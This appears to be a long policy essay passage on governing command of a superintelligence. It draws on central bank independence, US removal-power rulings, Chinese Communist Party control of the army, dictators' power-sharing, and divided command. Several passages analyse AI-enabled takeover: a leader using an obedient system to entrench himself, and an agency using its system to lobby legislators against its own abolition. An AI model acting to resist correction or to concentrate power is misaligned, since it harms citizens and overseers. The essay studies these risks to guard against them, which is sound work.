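$$L = \pi^2 + \lambda(\pi - \pi^e - k)^2$$

where *π* is inflation, *πᵉ* is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages and prices, *k* is the extra output politicians want beyond what the economy can sustain, and *λ* is the weight they put on output. When prices rise faster than people expected, labour is cheap for a while and firms produce more. In the model, each point of surprise inflation adds a point of output.

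Take *λ* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, and suppose the government promises zero inflation.

1. If people believe the promise and the government keeps it, output stays at its normal level and the loss is 0.5 × 16 = 8.
2. Once wages are fixed, the government does better by breaking the promise. Its best choice is inflation of *λk*/(1 + *λ*), or 1.33 percent, which cuts the loss to 5.33.
3. People can work this out too, so they expect inflation and raise wages in advance. For any expectation, the government's best choice satisfies *π*(1 + *λ*) = *λ*(*πᵉ* + *k*). Expectations are correct only when *πᵉ* = *π*, which gives inflation of *λk*, or 2 percent.
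4. Nobody is surprised, so output is no higher than before. The loss is now 4 + 8 = 12.

The freedom to choose has made everyone worse off, including the government, which would gain by tying its own hands.

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cares less about output than society does. If the banker's *λ* is 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4 percent and society's loss falls to 8.16, almost as low as under a promise that nobody could break. But this banker also does less in a crisis. If an oil shock cuts output, a policymaker with a *λ* of 0.5 uses inflation to offset a third of the fall, while Rogoff's banker offsets only an eleventh. The ideal appointee therefore dislikes inflation more than the public does but still gives some weight to output.

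### Whether independence works

Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had very independent central banks, and more than 7 percent in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which did not. The countries with independent banks did not have visibly slower growth or higher unemployment, much as the model predicts.

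Evidence from sixteen countries doesn't settle the question, though. Adam Posen argued that low inflation and independent banks have a common cause, a financial industry that opposes inflation and lobbies for both. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron found that independence explained little once they allowed for factors such as openness to trade and political instability. In a study of 72 countries, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where turnover among central bank governors was a better predictor. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, wrote that he never felt the temptation described in Barro and Gordon's model while he worked there. That could mean that the theory is wrong or that independence works as a remedy.

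Turkey's recent history suggests that political control of a central bank can be very harmful. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021. Official inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Independence probably helps, but only if it exists in practice as well as in law.

### Applying the argument to a superintelligence

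Politicians who commanded a superintelligence could have it design their campaigns, search opponents' tax returns for scandals, or rush out a risky project before an election. Advocates of an independent agency argue that politicians who foresee this should give command to a board of experts before they are tempted. The board could be modeled on the Federal Reserve, whose seven governors serve 14-year terms. One term expires every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in four years. Such a board would decide faster than Congress, and no single election could change its majority.

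Some misuse of a superintelligence does follow the logic of the inflation model. A system that designs medical treatments would be more useful with everyone's health records. The president might promise never to search the records for political secrets, but would be tempted to break the promise once the system had them. People who foresaw this would refuse to share their records, and the president would get neither the secrets nor the better treatments. If the president were unable to break the promise, people would be more willing to share their records, and the system could design better treatments.

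Surprise inflation fails because the public sees it coming and raises wages to protect itself. With most partisan misuse, such as a president ordering a superintelligence to win an election, the opposition may see it coming and still lose. The president then gains at the opposition's expense and has no selfish reason to give up command.

A president who expects to lose power does have a reason to create an independent agency. Tom Ginsburg explained the spread of constitutional courts in new democracies as a kind of insurance, which parties set up when they think their rivals may soon be in power. An independent agency could serve the same purpose. The best time to create it would be before a superintelligence exists, while every party can still imagine its rivals commanding one.

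### Goals and instruments

In 1994 Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer distinguished a central bank's freedom to choose its goals from its freedom to choose its instruments. They thought it should have only the second.

Britain follows this advice closely. Within a week of the 1997 election, the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank of England control of interest rates. The government still sets the inflation target, 2 percent a year, and a committee of nine votes on the interest rate that should achieve it. When inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to explain why in a public letter to the chancellor.

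The arrangement works because the Bank's goal is a number, which a separate statistics office publishes every month, and its main tool is a number too. An agency that commanded a superintelligence would have neither limit. Parliament could tell it to keep the ports open, and anyone could see whether they were. But the agency could do this by disabling a network that a foreign hospital depends on, reading every dockworker's messages, or persuading the public to accept a deal with the hackers. Most voters would consider the choice between these instruments political, and when a tool is this general, the freedom to choose instruments covers most of what governments do.

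Parliament could forbid particular methods, but the list would soon become very long. As it grew, the agency would increasingly just be carrying out Parliament's standing instructions.

A narrow mandate seems more workable. Parliament could give a board a fixed share of the system's computers, allow it to use them only for cancer research, and set the five-year survival rate as its target. The board would then resemble a central bank fairly closely, but somebody else would have to command the rest of the system.

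### Tucker's conditions

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, set out several conditions under which a democracy may legitimately give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. A central bank meets these conditions much more easily than an agency commanding a superintelligence would.

| Condition | Central bank setting interest rates | Agency commanding a superintelligence |
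|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, usually as an inflation target | Only for narrow tasks |
| Society's preferences are fairly stable | Yes; few people want high inflation | Not for most uses |
| Politicians have trouble keeping to a settled policy | Yes | Yes, but they may profit from breaking their word |
| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge their use | Mostly | The tools work by assumption, but the outside experts would know less than the system |
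| The agency makes no big choices about values, who gains and who loses, or political power | Disputed, especially since 2008 | No |
| The legislature is able to oversee the agency | Yes, through reports and hearings | Doubtful |

Even central banks struggle to meet the condition about values and power. After 2008 they bought bonds on a huge scale, which raised the prices of shares and houses and so favoured people who already owned them. Tucker wrote his book partly because he worried that central banks had taken on too much. An agency that commanded a superintelligence would fail this condition completely, since command would be a large share of the country's political power. By Tucker's standard, command should stay with elected politicians.

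A reasonable reply is that Tucker's conditions compare an agency with politicians whom voters can remove. If a leader could use a superintelligence to become impossible to remove, leaving command with elected politicians might not keep it under democratic control for long. An unelected board could then be the lesser evil even though it fails Tucker's test, depending on whether anyone could remove the board.

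### Who could correct the agency

A government that dislikes its central bank's decisions can change the target, wait for members' terms to end, or ask the legislature to abolish the bank, and the bank has no means of resisting. An agency with a superintelligence would have many ways to resist without threatening anyone. If legislators considered abolishing it, the agency could order the system to write each of them the most persuasive possible case against abolition, and its board might sincerely believe that this was a public service.

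If the system stopped obeying board members as soon as the legislature dismissed them, the legislature would hold final authority, as a minister does over a general. Any power to correct an agency therefore limits its independence.

In Britain, the Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy, including interest rates, in extreme economic circumstances, though doing so would be embarrassing for the government. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has issued one.

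Ministerial control of interest rates for 28 days would do limited damage, but each copy of a fast superintelligence could do about 23 years of work in that time. A prime minister could invoke the override on a pretext and have that work finished before Parliament voted. A British agency would therefore need a rule requiring Parliament to approve an override before it takes effect.

Parliament also could not make the agency permanent, because any later Parliament can repeal an ordinary act. The economist Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that delegating monetary policy to a central bank only moves the problem, since a government that would break a promise about inflation could also break its promise to leave the bank alone. Central banks keep their independence partly because a government gains little by taking back control and investors may punish it within hours. A government that took back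 a superintelligence would gain much more, and it could ask the superintelligence how to reassure investors.

### Jennings's commission

The AI strategist Charles Jennings made an early proposal for such an agency. Ufberg, in *What AI nationalization could really look like*, describes a 2023 essay in which Jennings argued for nationalizing key parts of AI and setting up a "Humane AI Commission" modelled loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission.

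By 2026 Jennings had a more modest plan. Companies would still build, own and sell their models, but a group of experts would have to approve the most powerful ones before release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. His reason had not changed much; according to Ufberg, he thinks AI is too powerful to leave to the heads of a few fiercely competitive companies.

The later plan would leave command with the companies, because a regulator that approves a system would not direct its use, just as a drug regulator does not tell patients when to take a drug. The earlier plan would have given the state much more power, but the commission Jennings chose as a model does not show that a commission can hold command, since the president kept the decision to use the bomb. The campaign group ControlAI also wants an independent agency, built from the government's existing AI safety institute,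 but that agency would be a regulator controlling the development of dangerous systems.

One familiar weakness of such agencies is capture by the industry they are supposed to control. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* quotes the airline regulator Alfred Kahn's explanation that a commission responsible for an industry's performance relies on the existing companies to deliver it, and so comes to confuse their interests with the public's. Jennings's reviewers would face this pressure from the start. An agency that ran its own superintelligence would face less of it, though it would still rely on others for chips and data centres, and it would have its own success to protect.

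The other weakness is that presidents can wear down an agency's independence. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was supposed to be free of political and industry influence. AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* describes how the White House cut back that freedom in 2025 through executive orders, without needing a new law. The president's budget office began to oversee the commission's rules, and the commission had to shorten its licensing timetable. It also had to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about radiation limits, although both have an interest in building reactors quickly to power AI.

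### Whether American law still allows it

For most of the past century, Congress could protect agency heads from dismissal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt removed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, because they disagreed about policy. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the commission used no executive power because its work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress later gave similar protection to dozens of agencies.

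*Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020) narrowed the rule. The bureau, which protects borrowers and bank customers, had a single director whom the president could remove only for cause. A law firm that the bureau was investigating argued that this was unconstitutional, and the court agreed by five votes to four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court recognised only two exceptions to the president's power of dismissal in these years, one for expert boards that did not use substantial executive power and one for junior officers with limited duties. The decision therefore already ruled out a superintelligence agency led by a single director with for-cause protection.

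The Supreme Court probably ruled out an agency run by a board protected from at-will dismissal on 29 June 2026, when it decided *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed the Federal Trade Commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He said they were out of step with his administration's priorities and did not accuse them of misconduct. The court upheld the dismissals and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. It held that an agency uses executive power when it makes binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them on the government's behalf.

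Chief Justice John Roberts also answered the argument for government by experts. He wrote that protecting officials from the president does not lead to "a promised land of technocratic governance", because those officials often become more subservient to Congress. This is a fair warning about an agency that depends on Congress for its annual budget, but it is less convincing about the Federal Reserve, which has its own income.

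A superintelligence agency that audited taxpayers or shut down criminal networks would clearly be using executive power. Congress could still create it, fill it with experts and call it independent, but the president could dismiss any member who refused an order. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned. The deputy attorney general also refused and lost his job, but the next official in line carried out the order the same evening.

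### The Federal Reserve's exception

On the same day, the Supreme Court let the Federal Reserve keep its independence. In August 2025, Trump had tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over claims that she made false statements on mortgage applications before taking office. No president had previously tried to remove a governor in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five of the nine justices held that she could stay while her lawsuit continued, because Trump had not given her the evidence or a proper chance to respond, and a social media post demanding her resignation did not meet that requirement.

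Trump may try again with a proper procedure. But the majority also held that the governors' protection is constitutional and that "cause" must be substantial. Courts should ask how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether the president really just wants a more agreeable replacement.

The exception rests on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it responded by placing the power to create money in a separate bank. The First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816, were also largely free of presidential control. Alexander Hamilton advocated a single strong executive but made an exception for this power, which politicians were most likely to abuse. Roberts's opinion quotes Hamilton, who wanted the First Bank under private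 directors who could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies".

The Federal Reserve's legal exception probably does not extend to a superintelligence agency, although the reasoning behind it sounds like a good argument for one. AI has no tradition of independence going back to the 1790s. Congress also could not easily use the exception by giving the system to the Federal Reserve. According to a footnote in *Trump v. Cook*, the ruling may not cover new regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy", and cyber operations are very far removed from monetary policy.

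Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. Brookings' *Fed independence after Trump v. Cook* suggests the reason is that a majority of the justices made a policy judgment that political control of money would have unacceptable consequences. If so, a future court might make the same judgment about a superintelligence, though this seems unlikely at present. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, whose votes saved the Federal Reserve, both joined the majority in *Slaughter*, and a president could also argue that the system was a weapon under the commander in chief.

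Congress has some weaker tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts, and can make appointments depend on the Senate's consent. Suppose a superintelligence obeyed only orders approved by at least four members of a five-member board, on which no party could hold more than three seats. A president who dismissed the two opposition members would be left with three, too few to give the system an order. The president could therefore idle the system by dismissing members, but could not gain command of it without persuading the Senate to confirm replacements. Congress would have to rule out temporary appointments, and the courts might decide that the arrangement was an unlawful way around *Slaughter*. Even if the courts accepted it, the system would stand idle in an emergency whenever fewer than four members agreed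 on an order.

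## Command by a ruling party

For almost a century, the Chinese Communist Party has insisted that its army must obey the party and nobody else. This is the opposite of the approach favored by advocates of an independent agency, who want to keep a superintelligence away from politicians. China's AI companies are the closest rivals to America's, so if an American president doesn't end up commanding the first superintelligence, the party may well do so.

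### The party and the gun

In December 1929, delegates from Mao Zedong's guerrilla army met at Gutian, a village in Fujian province. Some officers thought soldiers should fight and leave politics to others. The conference rejected this "purely military viewpoint" and put the army under the party's direction. Mao later gave the rule its lasting form: the party commands the gun, and the gun must never command the party. In November 2014, Xi Jinping marked the conference's anniversary by reminding 420 generals and senior military officials of this rule, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party and the military*.

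The People's Liberation Army still belongs to the party, not the state. Its larger units have two leaders of equal rank, a commander who directs the fighting and a political commissar who handles loyalty, morale and promotions. Both sit on the unit's party committee, and the commissar is usually its secretary. According to an official text, China Daily's *Strengthen the Party's Leadership and Organizations in the Military* (2021), the committees exercise "unified, collective" leadership and decide all major issues.

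Ruling parties appoint commissars because soldiers might not obey the party. An obedient superintelligence would not need watching, so its commissar would have to watch the human operator instead, perhaps by holding a second set of credentials required for every order. For example, a general who wanted to disable the network behind the attack on the ports would need the commissar's agreement. This would check a rogue general but not the party leader, because the general and the commissar both answer to him.

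### The chairman

The Central Military Commission runs the armed forces. Formally there are two commissions, one of the party and one of the state, but they normally have the same members. The chairman is almost always the party's civilian leader, and the other members are generals.

Collective leadership more or less stops at this level. Under the "chairman responsibility system", the chairman decides all major questions of defence. Xi has built up this system since 2012 (Snape, *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge*). The commission's rules are not public, but a Chinese journal article quotes some of them. The chairman must approve troop operations, senior appointments and the development of major weapons, and must sign every document the commission issues. Its vice chairmen need his permission to leave Beijing on an inspection.

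The system also ended an older arrangement in which the party's leader and the commission's chairman could be different people, as they were for more than a third of the time between 1981 and 2012. Under that arrangement, the principle that "the party commands the gun" did not settle who commanded on the party's behalf. In 1989 the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed using the army against protesters in Beijing, but Deng Xiaoping, whose only major office was the chairmanship, sent in the troops. Zhao spent the rest of his life under house arrest.

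Xi has since closed smaller gaps. Snape points out that the state commission takes office four to six months after the party commission, so in a crisis there could have been two chairmen with opposing views. A 2017 change to the party's charter fixed this. If Beijing classed a superintelligence as a major weapon, the existing rules would probably give command to one man.

### Who directs Chinese AI

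The chain of command for civilian AI involves more bodies. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, finds that ministries and agencies write almost all the regulations, while party bodies above them set the political direction. Three state bodies matter most here.

| State body | Its work on AI | Party leaders above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Writes binding rules; makes companies register and test their models | Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who chairs the party's cyberspace commission |
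| Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises on long-term research and funds major projects | Ding Xuexiang, who chairs the party's science and technology commission |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates AI policy and leads the plan to spread AI through the economy | Several, including He Lifeng, who runs the office of the party's economic commission under Xi |

The Chinese Communist Party set up the science and technology commission in 2023. IGCC (2025) compares the resulting system to China's highly centralised research system of the Cold War. But Sheehan is unsure how well the coordination works in practice, and the leadership never announced it. Party committees apparently fight over turf, as congressional committees do.

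The companies still build and run the models. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Beijing was coming out of a two-year crackdown on its technology companies, and the gap with America alarmed its leaders. According to Sheehan, they reconsidered how much to control these companies and how much to encourage them. Since then they have mostly left the companies' ownership alone and tightened controls on what can leave the country.

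In April 2026 the development commission blocked an American company's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that makes AI agents. This was the first confirmed use of China's security review of foreign investment to undo an AI deal, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026). The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that officials also met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. In October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, though foreigners could still use the models through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Some companies have asked their top engineers to hand in their passports, and The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek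 to other private firms* reports that it is hard to tell whether this is company policy or government guidance.

State investment, which can be well hidden, also gives a ruling party influence over companies. WireScreen (2026) traced 18.1 percent of the shares in the Beijing company of Moonshot, a leading AI start-up, to eighteen government bodies, none of which was on the register of direct shareholders. Even shares held through layers of funds make it harder for the company to refuse an official's request.

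The Cairo Review lists events that might push Beijing further, including a war over Taiwan, a lab that became indispensable while resisting guidance, and an American breakthrough while China still depended on private companies. A superintelligence could bring about several of these at once. Even then, the Review expects Beijing to start by placing party officials deeper inside the labs, demanding access and issuing direct instructions. If every important order needed a party secretary's approval, the secretary would be much like a commissar beside a commander.

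### The case for party command

Deng Xiaoping complained in 1986 that the United States in effect had three governments, which pulled in different directions at home. A party that directs the legislature, the courts and the army can give a superintelligence orders without waiting for a committee or a judge, and no branch can issue conflicting ones.

A ruling party can also plan for longer. China has written five-year plans since 1953, and its 2017 plan for AI set goals as far ahead as 2030. In America, by contrast, President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. A superintelligence might take on projects that last for decades, such as rebuilding the energy system, and new commanders with opposite aims could waste much of that work. A ruling party also would not have to prevent an election defeat to keep the system from its enemies.

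An obvious objection is that rulers without rivals become corrupt or incompetent. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives the party's answer, which is that it has discovered two ways to escape "the historical cycle of rise and fall": the people's oversight of government and the party's own "self-reform".

The Tsinghua economist Hu Angang argued in *China's Collective Presidency* (2014) that a group of leaders who divide the work, consult widely and decide together will make fewer mistakes than a single American president. This seems the best version of the argument for party command, because it offers continuity without depending on one person's judgment. But the book describes the party's leadership before Xi Jinping had finished changing it. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes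 to two.

Continuity also preserves bad policies. China limited most families to one child for about 35 years, and its population is now shrinking. The party can also change course abruptly, as it did when it dropped most of its COVID controls within days in December 2022. Self-reform is a weak safeguard against a bad leader because nobody in the party is well placed to reform its leader. Chinese citizens could not vote Mao out, and he led the party until he died.

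Ruling parties still have to replace their leaders, and a succession can be harder to schedule than an election. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor. A system that obeyed the chairman would need a way to identify the new chairman in the hours after his death.

### Svolik's two problems

Svolik (2012) argues that every dictator must control the population (the problem of authoritarian control) and get along with the powerful people who help him rule (the problem of authoritarian power-sharing). Power-sharing has been the more dangerous problem. Of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost office by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, coups removed about two-thirds and popular uprisings about a tenth.

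An obedient superintelligence would make the population easier to control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a robot army and police force that would suppress any uprising. Human soldiers are less dependable. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other units carried out the order, but Deng Xiaoping could not have known beforehand how many officers would refuse. Unlike robots, soldiers who save a dictator can also ask for a share of power in return.

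*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, by contrast, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because it crosses borders, resists alignment with a regime's values, and will leave many citizens unemployed and angry. The alignment argument does not apply if the superintelligence obeys the government. Foreign AI and unemployment would remain threats, though a government with a superintelligence could probably afford to support the unemployed. Their anger would also be much less dangerous to the state, because it would no longer need their work and they could not strike.

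### Colleagues without leverage

Power-sharing depends on threats. In Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the dictator's colleagues try to stop him from taking more than his share by threatening a coup. A simplified version shows why this often fails. Suppose the leader takes power that is worth *L* to his colleagues. If they accept it, they lose *L*. If they attempt a coup, it succeeds with probability *q* and restores what they had, but if it fails they lose *F*, which may include their lives. A coup is worth attempting only when

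$$q > 1 - \frac{L}{F}$$

If *F* is 40 and *L* is 10, the leader's colleagues need a better than 75 percent chance of success in a coup. If the leader takes only 2, they need 95 percent. A careful leader therefore takes a little at a time, and each step makes the next coup less likely to succeed. Eventually his colleagues can no longer credibly threaten him, and Svolik calls the result an established dictatorship.

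Soviet history shows that a party's power to remove its leader can depend on whom the military and security police support. In June 1957 most of the party's top committee voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev. He survived because the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, used military aircraft to bring members of the larger Central Committee to Moscow, where they overruled the vote. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later. In 1964 his colleagues tried again with the support of the security police and forced him out.

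With an obedient superintelligence, Khrushchev would not have needed Zhukov in 1957, and the police could not have helped his colleagues remove him in 1964. The chance of a successful coup would fall almost to zero, so the leader could take as much power as he liked. Davidson and colleagues note that a ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems. The party might keep its congresses and committees, but the leader alone would hold command.

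His colleagues might see this coming. If they expect to lose everything once the system works, *L* equals *F*, and any chance of success makes a coup worth attempting. They would therefore have the strongest reason to act before the system was ready. Knowing this, the leader might build the system in secret or remove them first. The last months before a superintelligence could be the most unstable in the party's history, even if the party was very stable afterward.

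### An emptied commission

Even without a superintelligence, Xi Jinping may already have freed himself from having to share power. In October 2022 the Central Military Commission consisted of Xi and six generals. Li Shangfu, the defence minister, lost his seat in 2023, and Miao Hua and He Weidong lost theirs in 2025. Miao's job had been to keep other officers loyal, as head of the department in charge of the army's political work.

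In January 2026 investigators turned to Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reports that the state commission removed both men on 28 August, leaving it with two active members. The official findings, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), were that the pair had formed cliques, taken huge bribes and been "disloyal and dishonest to the Party". In October the only general left, Zhang Shengmin, joined the Politburo, the party's top governing body, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026). He also helps run the commission that investigates officers for corruption.

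Five of the six generals are therefore gone, and none is known to have resisted. This looks like an established dictatorship. Snape declines to guess why Zhang and Liu fell, but she thinks the chairman responsibility system had already weakened the commission as a check on Xi before he removed the generals. Alternatively, the generals may have had real power, and Xi may have removed them because he feared it. The army's newspaper had accused Zhang and Liu of "seriously trampling" on the chairman's system. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and bribery may explain much of what happened. On either account, Xi had far more control over the commission than it had over him.

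The party's collective bodies took part, but they acted months after investigators had opened the case against Zhang and Liu, when refusing would have meant openly defying Xi. The Politburo approved the findings in September, and the Central Committee confirmed the expulsion of 16 military figures in October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026).

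The removals have also hurt the army. According to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026), many senior posts still seemed to have only acting or unconfirmed officers in August. A leader who dismisses experienced generals usually has to worry about losing a war, but if he had a superintelligence to plan operations, he could remove them whenever he liked.

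### Whether the party could keep collective control

Party institutions can restrain a leader without a coup. Svolik argues that these institutions help dictators and their colleagues share power by making promises more believable and making it easier for each side to monitor the other. If a committee must meet every month and a leader must retire after ten years, his colleagues will notice when he cancels a meeting or stays past his term.

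A superintelligence could make such rules much stronger. The party might have it refuse major orders unless four of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, had approved them. All seven could read its records, and it could stop obeying a general secretary as soon as the Central Committee elected another. This would enforce rules the party already has on paper. Its charter calls for collective leadership and forbids personality cults. The Chinese text of the October communique, 中国军网's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026), demands both strict "democratic centralism", in which members debate and vote, then obey the decision, and "centralised, unified leadership" by the party centre. In recent years the party has put much more effort into the second.

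Getting such a system built would be difficult. Rules hold only while somebody can punish the leader for breaking them, and China abandoned its rules on retirement in 2018 without resistance. Under the chairman responsibility system, Xi would also have to approve the design of any military version. His colleagues would be asking him to give up power when they have little to offer in return.

Other senior party leaders would have a better chance of sharing control under a new leader. After Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, the surviving leaders had seen what one man could do to them, and for a time they shared power. A successor to Xi who needed their votes might agree to joint control of a superintelligence, but probably only if the succession came before Xi had one built to obey him alone.

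### Honest reports

Dictators also have trouble finding out what is going on, because people who fear them tell them what they want to hear. In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, when the real figure was about 200 million. The state took grain from the villages as if the claims were true, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

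Part of the chairman responsibility system is meant to solve this problem. Snape writes that lower units must ask for instructions and report how they carried them out, while inspectors check on them and information services verify the information sent to the chairman. Outsiders don't know how well this works, and she notes that too many requests can cause a backlog. Officers who have seen five members of the commission disappear may also hesitate to report bad news.

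An obedient superintelligence would have no career to protect, and it could check a harvest report against satellite images, rail freight and electricity use. Li Keqiang, who later became premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that he relied on freight, electricity and bank loans because the official growth figures were "man-made". If the system also took over the officials' work, fewer people would be in a position to falsify reports. It would probably come close to ending false reporting on grain and steel.

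Opinions are harder to measure. The economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which the more a ruler frightens people, the less he knows about what they think of him. A superintelligence could infer a great deal from people's messages and purchases. People who knew this would hide more, but the superintelligence would probably still do better than any secret police. To learn what people think, the leader would have to want to hear its answers and exempt his own copy from the censorship that his regulators impose on everyone else's.

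A superintelligence could give the leader better information without doing the same for his colleagues, who need to know what he is doing to restrain him. His better information could also hurt ordinary citizens. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that some dictators tolerate a fairly free press because they need journalists to expose incompetent officials. A dictator with a superintelligence could find those officials himself, and would have one less reason to tolerate the press.

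## Dividing command among the branches

A dictator with an obedient superintelligence needs nobody's agreement. Constitutions that divide power are meant to ensure that somebody can always refuse the ruler. A country could apply the same idea to a superintelligence by letting no branch command it alone.

### Madison's argument

In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), Madison argued that written limits would not keep each branch within its powers. He thought each branch needed the power to resist the others, and its members needed selfish reasons to use it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, because government would be run by men, not angels. He expected the legislature to be the strongest branch, so he defended splitting it into two chambers.

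An obedient superintelligence is only as good as its orders. *Federalist 51* offers a useful test for any check on its commander, that a branch's means of defence should be "commensurate to the danger of attack". Congress's power to refuse money, a strong defence in 1788, would be a weak one against a president who already had a superintelligence. *Liberty by Design* concludes that new laws alone could not check such an executive, and that overseers would need AI of their own.

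The idea is much older than Madison. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a January 2026 essay by Andy Hall, notes that the Greek historian Polybius attributed Rome's stability to the power of its consuls, senate and assemblies to check one another. But those checks depended on people respecting them. In 133 BC the tribune Marcus Octavius vetoed a land reform, and its sponsor, Tiberius Gracchus, had the assembly remove him from office. Later, generals marched on Rome with soldiers who were personally loyal to them. A superintelligence could enforce a veto more reliably than Roman custom did, provided that nobody could change whose veto it recognised.

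The political scientist Daniel Deudney built a theory of security on this tradition. In *Bounding Power*, he treats both anarchy and concentrated rule as threats to people's safety and looks for arrangements in which powerful parties restrain each other. Technology matters, according to a Carnegie Council review, because it changes how much harm those parties can do, so an arrangement that was safe with older weapons may not be safe with newer ones. In *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), Deudney and Devanshu Singh apply republican constitutionalism to controlling a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites that article among works on the possibility that whoever develops superintelligence first could take over the world. If that is right, a constitution has to restrain the commander before the system works, because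 afterwards the other branches may be too weak to impose limits.

"Dividing command" can mean at least three designs, and they fail in different ways.

### Joint consent

Under joint consent, the system carries out specified orders only when more than one branch has approved them. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 already requires joint consent for some spying. A minister who wants to intercept someone's messages needs the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. In an urgent case the minister can act first, and the commissioner then has three working days to decide.

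Suppose the president alone can order the system to find the network behind the attack on the ports, but disabling a foreign network also requires the consent of a judge and a panel of legislators from both parties. When the system discovers that the network shares its servers with a hospital, the judge and the panel learn this at the same time as the president. If the panel refuses consent, the hospital is safe, but the ports stay closed. Because the panel can't order an alternative, joint consent protects people from bad orders much better than from inaction.

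Requiring several approvers stops more abusive orders but also blocks more good ones. Suppose each of three approvers would wrongly accept an abusive order 20 percent of the time and wrongly block a good order 10 percent of the time. If they judge independently, all three accept an abusive order only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but at least one blocks a good order 27 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is far too often for routine work such as running a tax office, but reasonable for orders that could end a democracy.

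The list of orders that need consent should therefore be short, and a president would try to get around it. Instead of ordering the system to disable a foreign network, the president might ask it to persuade the company that hosts the servers to switch them off. It would be safer to define the listed orders by their effects, so that any order likely to shut down a foreign network needs consent, whatever method it uses. An obedient system could give an honest forecast of whether an order would have that effect, which human lawyers would argue about at length.

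Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways to divide command of military AI. Each group of autonomous weapons could obey a different officer, or a large group could act only on orders that several people have approved. Under the second arrangement, bigger changes of strategy would need more approvals, and a court might have a veto. In the United States, *INS v. Chadha* would be an obstacle to giving legislators a share in such decisions.

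### Divided functions

A country could instead give each branch a different job. The legislature would write the rules, the executive would give orders within them, and courts could halt orders that broke them. This design is the closest to how democracies already work and probably the easiest to adopt.

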